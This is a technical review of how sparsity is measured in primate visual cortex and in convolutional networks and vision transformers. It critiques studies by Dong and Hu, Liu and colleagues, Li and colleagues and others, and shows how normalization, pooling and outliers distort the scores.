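Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, measured the last seven of VGG-19's 19 layers. The first four of these are convolutional, each with 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid. Dong and Hu counted each channel at each position as a unit, which gave 100,352 units per layer. The other three layers are fully connected, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. The images were Lehky and colleagues' 806 photographs and the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, which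 the network had not trained on.

For the raw responses, lifetime kurtosis was higher than population kurtosis in most cases. Both tended to rise through the four convolutional layers, although they were slightly higher in the second layer than in the third. Population kurtosis then fell sharply in the fully connected layers, while lifetime kurtosis fell or stayed about the same. In the first six layers, a few units had a lifetime kurtosis ten to a hundred times the median.

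Dong and Hu concluded that the last convolutional layer represents objects in detail and that the fully connected layers gradually replace this detail with features typical of whole categories. The scores are compatible with that account but don't test it. A row from a convolutional layer contains 196 positions for each channel, and in a photograph of an isolated object many of those positions cover only background. The fully connected layers have no spatial positions, so their rows could be less sparse for that reason alone.

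The output layer had the lowest kurtosis in most cases, which Dong and Hu expected because it produces a list of category probabilities instead of representing objects. But when a network is confident, one of the 1,000 probabilities is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, which gives a population kurtosis of about 995. The low values suggest that the researchers scored the layer before the softmax, the final step that turns raw scores into probabilities. These scores do not pass through a ReLU and can be negative, which may be enough to explain their low kurtosis.

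### Dividing by the mean

When Dong and Hu divided each unit's responses by that unit's mean, population kurtosis rose far above lifetime kurtosis in most cases, matching the order found in cortex. This division cannot change lifetime kurtosis, so only population kurtosis changed.

Units that are almost always silent cause this, because the division greatly amplifies their rare responses, as in the earlier on/off example. A unit that is on for 30% of images ends up with a response of 3.3 (1 divided by 0.3), and one that is on for one image in 10,000 ends up with a response of 10,000, however weak its response was before.

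Suppose an image activates 300 of a layer's 1,000 units at equal strength. Of those 300, 299 are on for 30% of images and one is on for only one image in 10,000. The row's raw kurtosis is −1.2. Dividing each unit's responses by their mean raises it to 995, about the highest value possible with 1,000 units. Dividing by the standard deviation instead is only slightly better, raising it to about 820.

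One such unit would distort only one row in 10,000. But if a layer of 100,352 units contained 10,000 of them, each image would activate one of them on average. Dong and Hu explained the rise in much the same way, noting that many units respond weakly or not at all to some images and that small means amplify the remaining responses.

Dong, Liu and Hu (2017) simulated the responses of 10,000 neurons to 2,000 images in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*. In one version, each neuron responded to a random selection of between 1 and 200 images, and its maximum response was a random number between 1 and 50. The researchers then added nonnegative random noise. The last noise level also had a high average, which gave every neuron a substantial baseline response.

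| Simulated responses | Lifetime kurtosis, mean | Lifetime kurtosis, median | Population kurtosis, median, raw | Population kurtosis, median, divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 70.4 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 597.8 |
| Low noise | 37.9 | 19.8 | 42.9 | 60.3 |
| Medium noise | 18.2 | 13.2 | 33.2 | 26.3 |
| Noise with a high baseline | 10.4 | 9.0 | 21.3 | 18.2 |

Without noise, dividing each neuron's responses by their mean multiplied population kurtosis by 13. A little noise removed most of this increase because it raised even the quietest neurons' means well above zero. With more noise, the division lowered population kurtosis, as it had in the monkey data. Real neurons usually have some spontaneous activity, while a ReLU unit can output exactly zero for thousands of images. The network and the cortex therefore have the same order after normalization for different reasons, so this agreement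 is not evidence that their codes are alike.

Before removing differences in scale from a ReLU layer, researchers should exclude units that respond to fewer than a set number of images, and report the cutoff.

### Noise, strength and the brain's order

The simulation may also help explain why the brain and the networks differ. Dong and colleagues concluded that it supports Lehky and colleagues' interpretation of the IT data, that each neuron responds to fairly simple features and the population covers a very large number of them. In most of their simulations, population kurtosis exceeded lifetime kurtosis, even though they had given each neuron only a few effective images.

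However, they had also given the neurons very different response strengths. If every response in the noiseless simulation had been equally strong, the median lifetime kurtosis and the population kurtosis would both have been about 15, and the mean lifetime kurtosis about 54. The cortex-like order of the medians in that simulation therefore came from differences in strength rather than from selectivity. This fits the earlier evidence that dynamic range explains the high population kurtosis in IT cortex.

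Without noise, the simulation's mean lifetime kurtosis was 70.4, higher than its mean population kurtosis of 44.6. Even low noise reversed that order. Some of the difference between brain and network could therefore come from noise in the recordings, since a trained network responds identically each time it processes the same image. Adding realistic noise to a network's responses before calculating their kurtosis would test this.

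Dong and Hu proposed a different explanation for the reversal in their network. VGG lacks the brain's feedback from higher to lower areas, inhibition between neighboring neurons, and communication between the two main visual pathways. The study did not test whether any of these differences affects sparsity.

### The tail index

Dong and Hu also used the Pareto tail index, which describes how slowly the probability of a response declines as its size increases. Researchers estimate it by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to only the largest responses. The index is 0 if the tail falls off exponentially, positive if it is heavier, and negative if it ends at a fixed maximum. In the monkey data, the mean index was higher for populations than for single neurons.

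In the network, the mean tail index was lower for populations than for single units in most cases, both before and after dividing responses by the mean. With normalized responses, the order of populations and single units therefore matched the order in cortex when measured by kurtosis, but was reversed when measured by the tail index.

Kurtosis is more sensitive to extreme values than the tail index is. One greatly amplified response can determine the kurtosis of a whole row. In the tail-index fit, the weight of an extreme response grows only with its logarithm. If the tail is the largest tenth of a row of 100,352 responses, the fit also includes about 10,000 responses, which further limits the effect of any one of them.

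Dong and Hu trusted the tail index more than kurtosis because it was designed for tails, while kurtosis describes a whole distribution. They suspected that noise had produced the kurtosis result. Noise is an unlikely cause because the network's responses don't vary between presentations, and in their later simulation noise reduced the normalized score. Their earlier remark about units with small means explains the result better.

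Silent units also cause problems for the tail index. In the simulations, the index described the largest 10% of responses, but without noise each neuron responded to at most 10% of the images, and to about 5% on average, so about half of a typical tail was zeros. Adding low noise replaced the zeros with other values and lowered the mean index for single neurons from 6.35 to 0.26. The same problem would affect any ReLU unit that responds to fewer than a tenth of the images, so the tail index can't be used to decide which order is correct for a network with many such units.

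### How many images are enough?

To test how their scores depended on sample size, Dong and Hu drew random sets of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images from the 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated each draw ten times and compared the results with those from the full set.

Lifetime kurtosis settled in the convolutional layers only above about 10,000 images, and at that point it was still rising quickly in the first two fully connected layers. Population kurtosis on raw responses approached a stable value as the researchers added units, and they judged that about 10,000 units were necessary. When they divided the responses by the mean, population kurtosis kept rising, though more and more slowly.

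A few hundred images are too few to measure the selectivity of a unit that rarely responds. A unit that responds to one image in 1,000 has a true kurtosis of 995. With 806 images, it has a 45% chance of responding to none of them and looking dead. It has a 36% chance of responding once, which gives a kurtosis of 801, and a 14% chance of responding twice, which gives 398. With 50,000 images, it would respond about 50 times, and its measured kurtosis would be close to the true value. A unit that responds to one image in 10,000 has a 92% chance of looking dead in the smaller set.

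Scores from a few hundred images therefore fail to identify many of the most selective units and are inaccurate for others. The continued rise in the fully connected layers suggests that some of their units respond strongly to very few photographs, so the average for those layers may be too low even with 50,000 images.

The order of the layers is more stable than the values. Dong and Hu found a similar pattern from layer to layer at every sample size. The journal version, *Statistics of Visual Responses to Image Object Stimuli from Primate AIT* (2017), emphasizes this stability and reports that the statistics across layers "do not substantially change" with more neurons and images. The preprint instead stressed that conclusions could change substantially. Both statements can be true because a comparison between layers can hold while every value continues to rise.

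The preprint also inferred that 806 images and 674 neurons were too few to characterize IT cortex. That doesn't follow from the network alone, because the number of images needed depends on how rare strong responses are, and most of the recorded neurons responded fairly broadly. A year later, Dong and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 images and 10,000 simulated neurons and reached the milder conclusion that recording more neurons would probably not change which of the two scores was higher.

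### One position or a whole channel?

A sample of 10,000 units from one of these convolutional layers is also less varied than it sounds, because it contains each of the 512 filters about 20 times, at different positions. Pooling each channel over its positions avoids this repetition but can completely change the lifetime score, as with the vertical-edge channel.

The table shows the responses of three invented channels, each with four positions, to four images. The scores are the rescaled Treves-Rolls S. The last column gives the proportion of zeros among each channel's 16 responses.

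| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | S, mean over positions | S, channel average | S, channel maximum | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving spot | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| One full image | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Large and small | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 69% |

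The first channel detects something that appears in every image, but in a different place each time. The second detects something found only in image 1. The two are equally selective when scored position by position, but after pooling the first has the lowest possible score and the second has the highest. The type of pooling also matters. The third channel's average is the same for a weak response everywhere as for a strong response in one place, but its maximum is four times as high for the strong response.

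The effect is larger on a grid of realistic size. If each of 196 positions is independently on for 10% of images, every position has an S of 0.90, but the channel's average has an S of about 0.04. The drop would be smaller in a real network because neighboring positions are correlated.

Whether to measure a channel at a single position or pool it over all positions depends on the question and on the network's design. A single position more closely matches a neuron that responds to only part of the visual field. Pooling is better for testing whether a filter responds to a kind of object wherever it appears. VGG's first fully connected layer has separate weights for different locations, so the location of a response can affect the network's output. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, the final classifier receives only the average of each channel in the last convolutional layer.

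Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, pool the counts instead of the responses. They define a channel's sparsity as the proportion of zeros over all images and positions. The first two channels in the table both score 75%, so this measure cannot distinguish a feature that is rare among images from one that covers a small part of every image. Their score for a whole layer is the proportion of zeros in the entire table, which merges lifetime and population sparsity into one number.

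Potgieter and colleagues used these scores to study batch normalization, which rescales each channel's values during training. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, four times with batch normalization and four times without. Average test accuracy was 86.0% with it and 79.4% without. They concluded that batch normalization's effect on sparsity was not a significant factor in how well the networks handled new images.

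### Sparsity and recognition, category by category

Liu, Zhen and Liu (2020), in *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured population sparsity in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-11 except the output. They averaged each channel over its positions, then over the 50 validation images in each ImageNet category, so each row of their table represents a category instead of an image. They then computed the Treves-Rolls S for each row.

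Median S was below 0.4 in every layer, and no category scored above 0.6. S tended to rise with depth, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.40 in AlexNet and 0.36 in VGG-11. However, the first layer scored slightly higher than the next ones, and the largest increase among the convolutional layers came at the last one. S rose similarly for Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories that neither network had trained on, with correlations of 0.35 in AlexNet and 0.25 in VGG-11.

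These values of S are not comparable with those from other studies because Liu, Zhen and Liu transformed the data in two steps before scoring. They first standardized each channel across categories by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This produced negative numbers, so they then rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1. A zero in the final table is therefore the lowest standardized value, not the absence of a response.

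S then depends mainly on how far that lowest value lies below the row's average. If the distance is d standard deviations, 1 − a is 1/(1 + d²), so a score of 0.4 corresponds to a d of about 1.2. For 256 channels with normally distributed values, d would be about 2.8 and S about 0.11. The earlier score of 0.68 for rectified noise was measured from a different zero point, so the lower scores here do not show that these layers are less sparse than noise.

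The researchers also took absolute values before scoring and described the result as similar. But the correlations printed for that check are −0.44 and −0.52, which would mean that sparsity fell with depth. Either the signs are misprints or the trend depends on how one treats negative values.

They trained a simple classifier to identify the 256 Caltech categories from the activations of the second fully connected layer, then correlated each category's S with the classifier's accuracy for it. In AlexNet the correlation was significant from the fourth convolutional layer onward, reaching 0.43 in the fifth convolutional layer and 0.69 in the second fully connected layer. In a regression, sparsity in the fully connected layers accounted for 52% of the variation in accuracy between categories, and sparsity in the convolutional layers for 20%. The results for VGG-11 were similar.

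Averaging over a category before scoring could also explain these correlations. Suppose every image activates only one of ten units, so that each image has an S of 1. If all the images in a category activate the same unit, the category's average also has an S of 1. If ten images activate ten different units, the average is flat and its S is 0. The first category would be much easier to recognize because the network responds to its images in the same way, even though the individual responses in both categories are equally sparse. Scoring single images and then averaging the scores would separate the two explanations. The strongest correlation also came from the layer that supplied the classifier's input.

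The controls give better evidence about what causes the rise with depth. When the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, sparsity fell with depth instead, with correlations of −0.53 in AlexNet and −0.82 in VGG-11. Shuffling only the biases removed the rise (0.10 and −0.15), as did replacing every ReLU with the identity function (−0.21 and −0.32). Deeper layers have smaller grids, so a channel average covers fewer positions there, but this alone cannot produce the rise because the shuffled networks had the same grids. The rise depends on the particular arrangement of trained weights and on the ReLU. But each control also leaves a network that no longer works as trained, so the results aren't evidence that training made the code sparser in order to improve recognition.

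### Newer measurements

Liu, Zhen and Liu found a similar rise in GoogLeNet (2014) and the 152-layer ResNet (2015). More recent studies of ResNets have measured only population sparsity.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity in ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They applied the Hoyer ratio across channels, separately for the channels' activations and their contributions, which estimate how much each channel raises or lowers the network's score for its top category. They summed both activations and contributions over positions.

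Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, and they became sparser with depth. An active channel can have little effect on the network's answer, so a population score based on activations may overstate how many channels matter for an image. The same few channels could in principle dominate for every image, but this is less likely because the average contributions for different categories varied in more independent ways in later layers.

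*SparseDVFS* (2026), a study of saving energy by adjusting processor speed, counted zeros in ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 on about 50,000 ImageNet images. A substantial share of the networks' operations had more than 50% zeros, and the median was often above 50%. Hardware can save work by skipping multiplications by zero, but a high proportion of zeros is weak evidence of selectivity, because a ReLU turns half of any noise that is symmetric around zero into zeros.

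No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared lifetime and population sparsity in a newer convolutional network. The evidence for the reversal of the cortical order therefore comes from AlexNet and two versions of VGG. The reversal may not hold in designs such as ConvNeXt (2022), which uses GELU instead of ReLU and so has few units with an output of exactly zero.

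## Measurements of vision transformers

In a convolutional network with ReLUs, the obvious place to score a unit is the ReLU output. Vision transformers have several places where a unit could be scored, and a measure that works at one can fail at another.

ViT-B/16, a standard model, has 12 layers, called blocks, and divides each image into 196 patches. Each token is a list of 768 numbers. A block first subtracts the list's mean and divides by its standard deviation (layer normalization). Attention then produces an update, which the block adds to the original list. The block normalizes the new list and passes it to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small network with the wider hidden layer. The MLP computes 3,072 weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each, and combines the results into a second update of 768 numbers, which the block also adds. The running total is called the residual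 stream.

| Place | Entries per token | Values | Valid measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 768 | Positive and negative | Kurtosis; the other three on absolute values |
| MLP, before the nonlinearity | 3,072 | Positive and negative | Kurtosis; proportion above zero |
| MLP, after a ReLU | 3,072 | Zero or positive | All four; proportion of zeros |
| MLP, after a GELU | 3,072 | Positive, or slightly negative | Kurtosis; the other three once negatives are dealt with; proportion above a stated cutoff |

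The raw Treves-Rolls score does not work on signed values, and taking absolute values to fix this merges strong positive and strong negative responses. Suppose a residual dimension has a value of 8 for pictures of dogs, −8 for pictures of beaches, and 0 for everything else, and that dogs and beaches each make up 10% of the images. With absolute values, the dimension is nonzero for 20% of images and has an S of 0.80. Scoring the positive and negative parts separately gives 0.90 for each and shows the two preferences.

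Absolute values are reasonable in the residual stream, because later layers multiply each entry by weights of either sign, but they are misleading before the MLP's nonlinearity. A GELU turns −3 into −0.004 and −6 into practically zero, so a score based on absolute values would count both as strong responses even though they have almost no effect on the rest of the network.

The axes of the residual stream are also partly arbitrary, which Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) take into account when choosing units in *IRIS*. Rotating all the lists in the same way, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves the network's output unchanged but can change every sparsity score. For example, a rotation can turn the list 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which lowers its S from 1 to 0. The MLP's hidden layer can't be freely rotated in this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately.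 A score for a single hidden unit therefore has a clearer meaning than one for a single residual dimension.

### Few exact zeros after a GELU

The small negative outputs of a GELU have a large effect on scores. If the weighted sums are normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, S is 0.68 after a ReLU. After a GELU, it is 0.81 if the negative outputs keep their signs, 0.72 if the researcher sets them to zero, and 0.63 if the researcher uses absolute values. Keeping the signs gives the highest score because the negative outputs lower the mean.

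Counting active units is even less stable. With the same noise, 98% of the GELU's outputs are larger than 0.01 in absolute value, 77% are larger than 0.1, and 37% are larger than 0.2. The share drops sharply between the last two cutoffs because no negative output goes below about −0.17. The fraction of active units therefore means little without the cutoff, and a cutoff chosen for one layer may not suit another whose activations have a different scale.

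### Patches, whole images and the class token

Pooling a unit over patches changes its lifetime score in the same way as pooling a channel over positions. For example, a hidden unit that activates independently on 2% of patches, always at the same strength, would respond to about four of the 196 patches in a typical image. It would be very sparse over patches, but 98% of images would contain at least one patch that activates it.

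| Response used for each image | Lifetime S |
|---|---|
| One fixed patch | 0.98 |
| Average over patches | 0.20 |
| Maximum over patches | 0.02 |

When values are signed, taking the maximum over patches can also discard a dimension's strongest response. For example, a dimension with a value of −8 on one patch and roughly 0 on the rest would have a maximum near 0.

Each image has only one class token, so its activations need no pooling. However, a unit's score on the class token reflects a different function from its score on patch tokens, so an average of the two scores would be hard to interpret.

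### Sparse activations after training

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of zeros in transformers. It measured zeros in the MLP's hidden layer and avoided the cutoff problem by training vision transformers with a ReLU instead of a GELU. This change lowered accuracy only slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58% on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 categories.

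In an untrained network, about half the hidden activations are non-zero, as with any noise centered on zero. In the trained ViT-B/16, only 6.3% were non-zero, or about 194 of the 3,072 units for an average token. All 12 layers were sparse, the middle ones more so than the first and last few. Training on the smaller ImageNet-1k, which has a tenth of the images and 1,000 categories, gave similar levels of sparsity.

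Counting zeros records only whether each unit is active for each token, so the 6.3% is both the average share of units that a token activates and the average share of tokens that activate a unit. The statistic therefore cannot show a difference between population and lifetime sparsity. It also describes tokens, not whole images. An image would activate 6.3% of the layer if the same units were active at every patch, but nearly all of the layer if units were active independently at each patch.

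An average of 6.3% could also come from a few units that are always active and many that never are. Li and colleagues ruled this out for T5, a language model, using about 410,000 tokens. In its first layer, 93.5% of the units were active for less than a tenth of the tokens, and every unit was active for at least one. Li and colleagues report no equivalent check for the vision transformers.

Their finding that larger transformers are sparser is also based mainly on T5. When they changed only the depth, many middle layers of a 32-layer version had less than 1% non-zero activations, while every layer of the shallower versions had more. When they changed only the width, wider layers had a smaller percentage of active units but a larger number of them. The vision transformers they compared (Base, Large and Huge) differ in both depth and width, and all three had sparse activations. The closest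 controlled evidence from vision comes from a convolutional network, ResNet-18, where widening lowered the percentage of active units in nearly every layer.

### Random labels and random images

The fall from 50% to 6.3% could be a sign that units have learned to detect particular things. Li and colleagues retrained the vision transformer on three kinds of meaningless data to test whether sparsity depends on having something to detect.

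| Training data | Non-zero activations | Change from normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | Below 10% in every layer | First five layers sparser, the rest denser |
| Images of random pixels | Below 10% in every layer | First four layers sparser, last few denser |
| Random pixels and random labels, never repeated | About 10% to 20% in the middle layers | First four layers sparser, middle layers denser |

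The random labels test whether sparsity comes from meaningful categories, and the random pixels test whether it comes from the structure of natural images. In the third experiment no example appears twice, so the network cannot memorize the training set. This tests whether sparsity comes from having enough capacity to memorize it. Each change affected the level of sparsity, but none brought it close to the 50% of an untrained network.

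Layers in a network trained on random pixels are about as sparse as those in a normal network, although their units cannot have learned to detect fur or wheels from such images. High sparsity is therefore not evidence that units represent meaningful features. The untrained network is too easy a baseline, because training makes activations sparse whatever the data. A network trained on random labels is a better baseline. Differences from it, such as the denser deep layers, are more likely to reflect what a network learned from real categories.

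Li and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the cause is how training starts. Suppose the network's output is a sum in which each hidden unit contributes its activation pᵢ times a list of output weights vᵢ, and training reduces the squared distance between the output f and a target y. For an active unit, half that squared distance changes with pᵢ at the rate

vᵢ · (f − y) = pᵢ|vᵢ|² + (terms pairing vᵢ with the other units' weights and with y)

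At the start of training the output weights are random, so the terms in brackets average to zero. The remaining term is positive, so lowering the activation reduces the error on average. An active unit with random output weights adds noise to the output, and training initially reduces this noise by lowering the unit's activation. The proof covers only the first step, because after it the weights are no longer independent of the targets. In the experiments, the activations kept getting sparser for some time after the first step and then leveled off.

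The researchers saw this happen in BERT, another language model, where the weighted sums were at first centered on zero but soon shifted to negative values. Such a shift raises S even for pure noise, as a negative bias does. If the mean of the noise is 1.53 standard deviations below zero, a ReLU leaves 6.3% of it non-zero and S is 0.96.

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that adding random noise to a network's inputs during training also makes its activations sparse, across many tasks, datasets, architectures and nonlinearities. The resulting sparse units specialized in features that vary a lot across the dataset. So a sparse unit may well respond to a real feature, but confirming this requires examining its responses, since a unit trained on random pixels can be just as sparse.

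### A few very large activations

A population score in the residual stream may depend almost entirely on one or two entries. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few activations far larger than the rest in both language models and vision transformers. Among vision transformers, they examined the Large versions of CLIP (trained to match images with captions), DINOv2 (trained on images without labels) and MAE (trained to fill in missing patches). For a given image, CLIP and DINOv2 each had fewer than four of these activations in a layer's output. The activations always occurred in the same few dimensions, but on different patches for different images. MAE had none, although its dimension 927 was large for every token.

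Sun and colleagues plot the sizes of massive activations for vision transformers but tabulate them only for language models. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token has two, averaging −1,277.5 and −787.8, while the median size in the same layer is about 0.4. The token has 5,120 dimensions, so its excess kurtosis cannot exceed about 5,115. The two massive activations alone raise it to roughly 3,000.

Much smaller outliers are enough to dominate the scores. The next table gives scores for a token with 1,024 dimensions, the width of the Large vision transformers. The entries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, except that one may be an outlier. All the measures except kurtosis use the absolute values of the entries.

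| Largest entry | Excess kurtosis | Treves-Rolls S | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier | 0 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 838 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The token scores as very sparse on three of the four measures when the outlier is 100, although its other 1,023 entries are noise. The Gini index hardly changes, so it is the safest measure here. Layer normalization does not help, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation cannot change a token's kurtosis. Normalizing each dimension over all images and patches helps more. If the outlier's dimension is large on one patch in 196 and near zero elsewhere, dividing by its standard deviation reduces the outlier from 100 to about 14 and the token's kurtosis to about 25.

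These activations matter to the network, but they carry almost no information about the image because their values stay nearly constant across images. Accuracy on ImageNet dropped significantly when Sun and colleagues set the two largest ones in CLIP to zero, but it hardly changed when they used the average values instead. The activations therefore work like a bias, and a population score that depends on them measures the size of that bias.

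### One pattern on background patches

Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues (2024) measured sparsity directly in *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks* and found what is probably the same phenomenon. They computed kurtosis across dimensions for every patch, excluding the class token, at every layer of three transformers: a standard ViT-B/16, a CLIP version of it, and a smaller design called CCT. In all three, very sparse patches appeared abruptly partway through the network.

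The sparsest patches were the least interesting, such as sky, blank walls and large areas of uniform texture, and they had nearly the same activation pattern. When Robinson and colleagues took the sparsest patch from each image and correlated the patterns between images, the average correlation was 0.996 in the CLIP model, 0.979 in CCT and 0.927 in the standard ViT. They call the pattern a "null code" because it seems to mark parts of the image that don't help to identify the object. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features taken from transformers, had a similar pattern, mostly in a single channel.

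These correlations resemble the pseudosparseness index from the cortical recordings, where values near 1 mean that the same neurons dominate for every stimulus. They cover only the sparsest patch from each image, so they don't describe the patterns on ordinary patches. Contrary to the usual reading of a high population score, the patches with the highest kurtosis in these networks are the ones where the pattern depends least on the image's content.

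Researchers disagree about what the large activations are for. A common proposal is that the network stores information about the whole image in uninformative patches, and that spare tokens, called registers, give it a better place to store this information. In a DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues found the large activations in only one register and no longer in any patch. They replaced every register's values with fixed averages, which would remove any information about the particular image. The Large model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.3% to 86.2%. This is good evidence against the storage proposal for classification, though other tasks might depend more on the registers.

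*Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports that in diffusion transformers, which generate images, the largest activations also occupy a few fixed dimensions, but their values vary relatively little from patch to patch. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports these large activations in every layer of one such model and in models of different sizes. A researcher could remove much of the problem in CLIP by leaving out background patches, but in diffusion transformers would have to leave out the dimensions themselves.

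### No comparison of lifetime and population sparsity

No published study appears to report both lifetime and population sparsity for a vision transformer. Robinson and colleagues scored only rows, and Li and colleagues used the proportion of zeros, which has the same average for rows and columns. It is therefore unknown which of the two sparsities is higher in a vision transformer. The results from AlexNet and VGG don't help answer this, because they came from ReLU units with many exact zeros and depended on how the researchers selected and normalized those units.

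The large activations also make measured selectivity depend on how values are pooled over patches. Suppose a dimension has one very large value per image, always of the same size, at a random one of 196 patches. At any fixed patch, the dimension is large for about one image in 196, which gives it a lifetime kurtosis of about 191. Its maximum over patches is the same for every image, so the lifetime S of that maximum is 0. A study that reported only one of these measurements could make the dimension appear extremely selective or not selective at all.

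### Orientation tuning

Mohan and colleagues tested whether units in vision transformers respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in V1 do. They showed the models striped gratings and controlled the orientation of the stripes. They did not score sparsity, which is calculated without regard to what the images show.

They used 720 gratings, with 36 orientations in 5-degree steps, five stripe widths and four positions of the stripes. They averaged each unit's responses over patches, combined the four stripe positions by taking the root mean square, and kept the stripe width that gave the strongest tuning. This left 36 responses, one per orientation. After subtracting the smallest response from all of them, they calculated an orientation selectivity index (OSI):

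OSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

Each response is represented by an arrow at twice the orientation's angle, so that 0 and 180 degrees, which look the same, give the same direction. The index is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the sum of their lengths. It is 1 if the unit responds to only one orientation and 0 if the arrows cancel.

Three invented units show how this differs from lifetime sparsity over the same 36 responses:

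| Unit's responses | Lifetime S | OSI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at 0° and 5°, otherwise zero | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| Equal at 0° and 90°, otherwise zero | 0.97 | 0 |
| Smooth curve, 10 + cos 2θ | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The first two units have the same set of numbers in a different order, so every sparsity score is the same for both. Mohan and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the orientation labels many times and counting a unit as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced an index as high as the real one. This test would not work with S or kurtosis, because shuffling only reorders the numbers and leaves every sparsity score unchanged.

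One weakness of the index is that it can count a unit as clearly tuned even if orientation barely affects the unit's output. The third unit's response varies only between 9 and 11, but subtracting the minimum removes the baseline, so it gets the same OSI as a unit that varies between 0 and 2.

The researchers applied the index to residual dimensions, MLP units, and features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each token's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Their main results use the autoencoder features. Sparsity scores for these features would be hard to interpret, because the autoencoder's training penalizes activity and the researcher chooses the size of the penalty. Counts of active features also vary widely. *Prisma* (2025), which describes a toolkit for this kind of analysis, reports more than 500 per patch in a CLIP model and 122,631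 for the class token in an autoencoder from another image encoder.

Across models trained in different ways, orientation-selective features were most common in early layers. DINOv3 had more of them than its predecessor, DINOv2, but they were more broadly tuned. MAE kept the most in its deep layers, and AIMv2, which is trained to predict an image piece by piece, lost them earliest. The tuned features generally responded to a range of angles similar to that of V1 neurons.

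Mohan and colleagues also measured whether gratings with similar orientations produce similar patterns across all the residual dimensions. In most models this similarity rose and then fell with depth. It lasted until about 60% of the way through the DINO models but had collapsed by 10% of the way through AIMv2. In MAE it was still rising at the last layer. Within most families, models of different sizes had nearly the same curve of similarity against depth.

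The researchers concluded that the training objective matters most. The differences between models are large enough to make this plausible, but the models were also trained on different images. The cleanest check on the effect of training data compared two models that differ only in their data. Both were trained on captions, so the check covers only one of the objectives.

OpenCLIP, a caption-trained model, has public checkpoints that allow individual MLP units to be followed through training. Compared with the untrained network, the early and middle layers gained orientation-selective units and the deep layers lost them. The deep layers still carried information about orientation. In every layer of every model tested, a linear readout of the average patch activations recovered a grating's orientation, accounting for more than 95% of the variance.

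## What a sparsity score predicts

A sparsity score is more useful if it helps predict other properties, such as which images a unit prefers, how closely a network resembles the brain, or whether a person could describe what a unit responds to. Researchers have looked for such links by making networks more or less sparse and by asking judges what individual units respond to.

### Sparsity and a preference for textures

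Neurons in the macaque areas V2 and V4 respond more strongly to images with the complex structure of natural textures than to noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail. V1 neurons show little or no such preference. In *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* (2017), Zhuang, Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in AlexNet, a 19-layer VGG network and SHMAX, a stack of sparse coding layers that learns without labels.

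The study used 1,000 texture photographs, 40 from each of 25 kinds, and two synthetic images made from each photograph. The noise image kept the strength of every spatial frequency in the photograph but had shuffled phases, which determine where light and dark fall. The texture image began as random noise, which was adjusted step by step until the correlations between the outputs of many small filters matched those in the photograph. The texture image looks like the original texture to a human observer.

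For each unit (one channel at one position), they then calculated a modulation index:

M = average over image pairs of (t − s) / (t + s)

Here t is the response to the texture image and s the response to its noise partner. M is 1 for a unit that responds only to textures, −1 for a unit that responds only to noise, and 0 for a unit with no preference. Pairs that produced no response did not count.

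The mean of M was close to zero in the first layer of each model and clearly positive in the highest layers. To see whether mean M was related to sparsity, the researchers computed four measures of sparsity from responses to 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Three were lifetime measures: 1 − a, kurtosis, and the proportion of images to which a unit did not respond. The fourth, a population measure, was 1 − a across the units of a layer.

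They then changed the sparsity of AlexNet by adding to the training objective a penalty on the sum of one layer's responses. They tried nine penalty strengths for the second layer and seven for the fourth, training five networks at each strength. Sparser versions of a layer had a higher mean M, with a correlation of 0.75 in the second layer and 0.95 in the fourth. If each penalty strength counts as one data point, the 95% confidence interval for the second-layer correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so these results give little evidence that the correlation differs between the layers. SHMAX's learning rule includes a similar penalty, and strengthening it in any of the three highest layers also raised both sparsity and M.

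The results were qualitatively similar with all four sparsity measures, so the link is unlikely to be an artifact of one formula. But they don't show whether lifetime or population sparsity matters more, because a penalty on every response in a layer tends to increase both.

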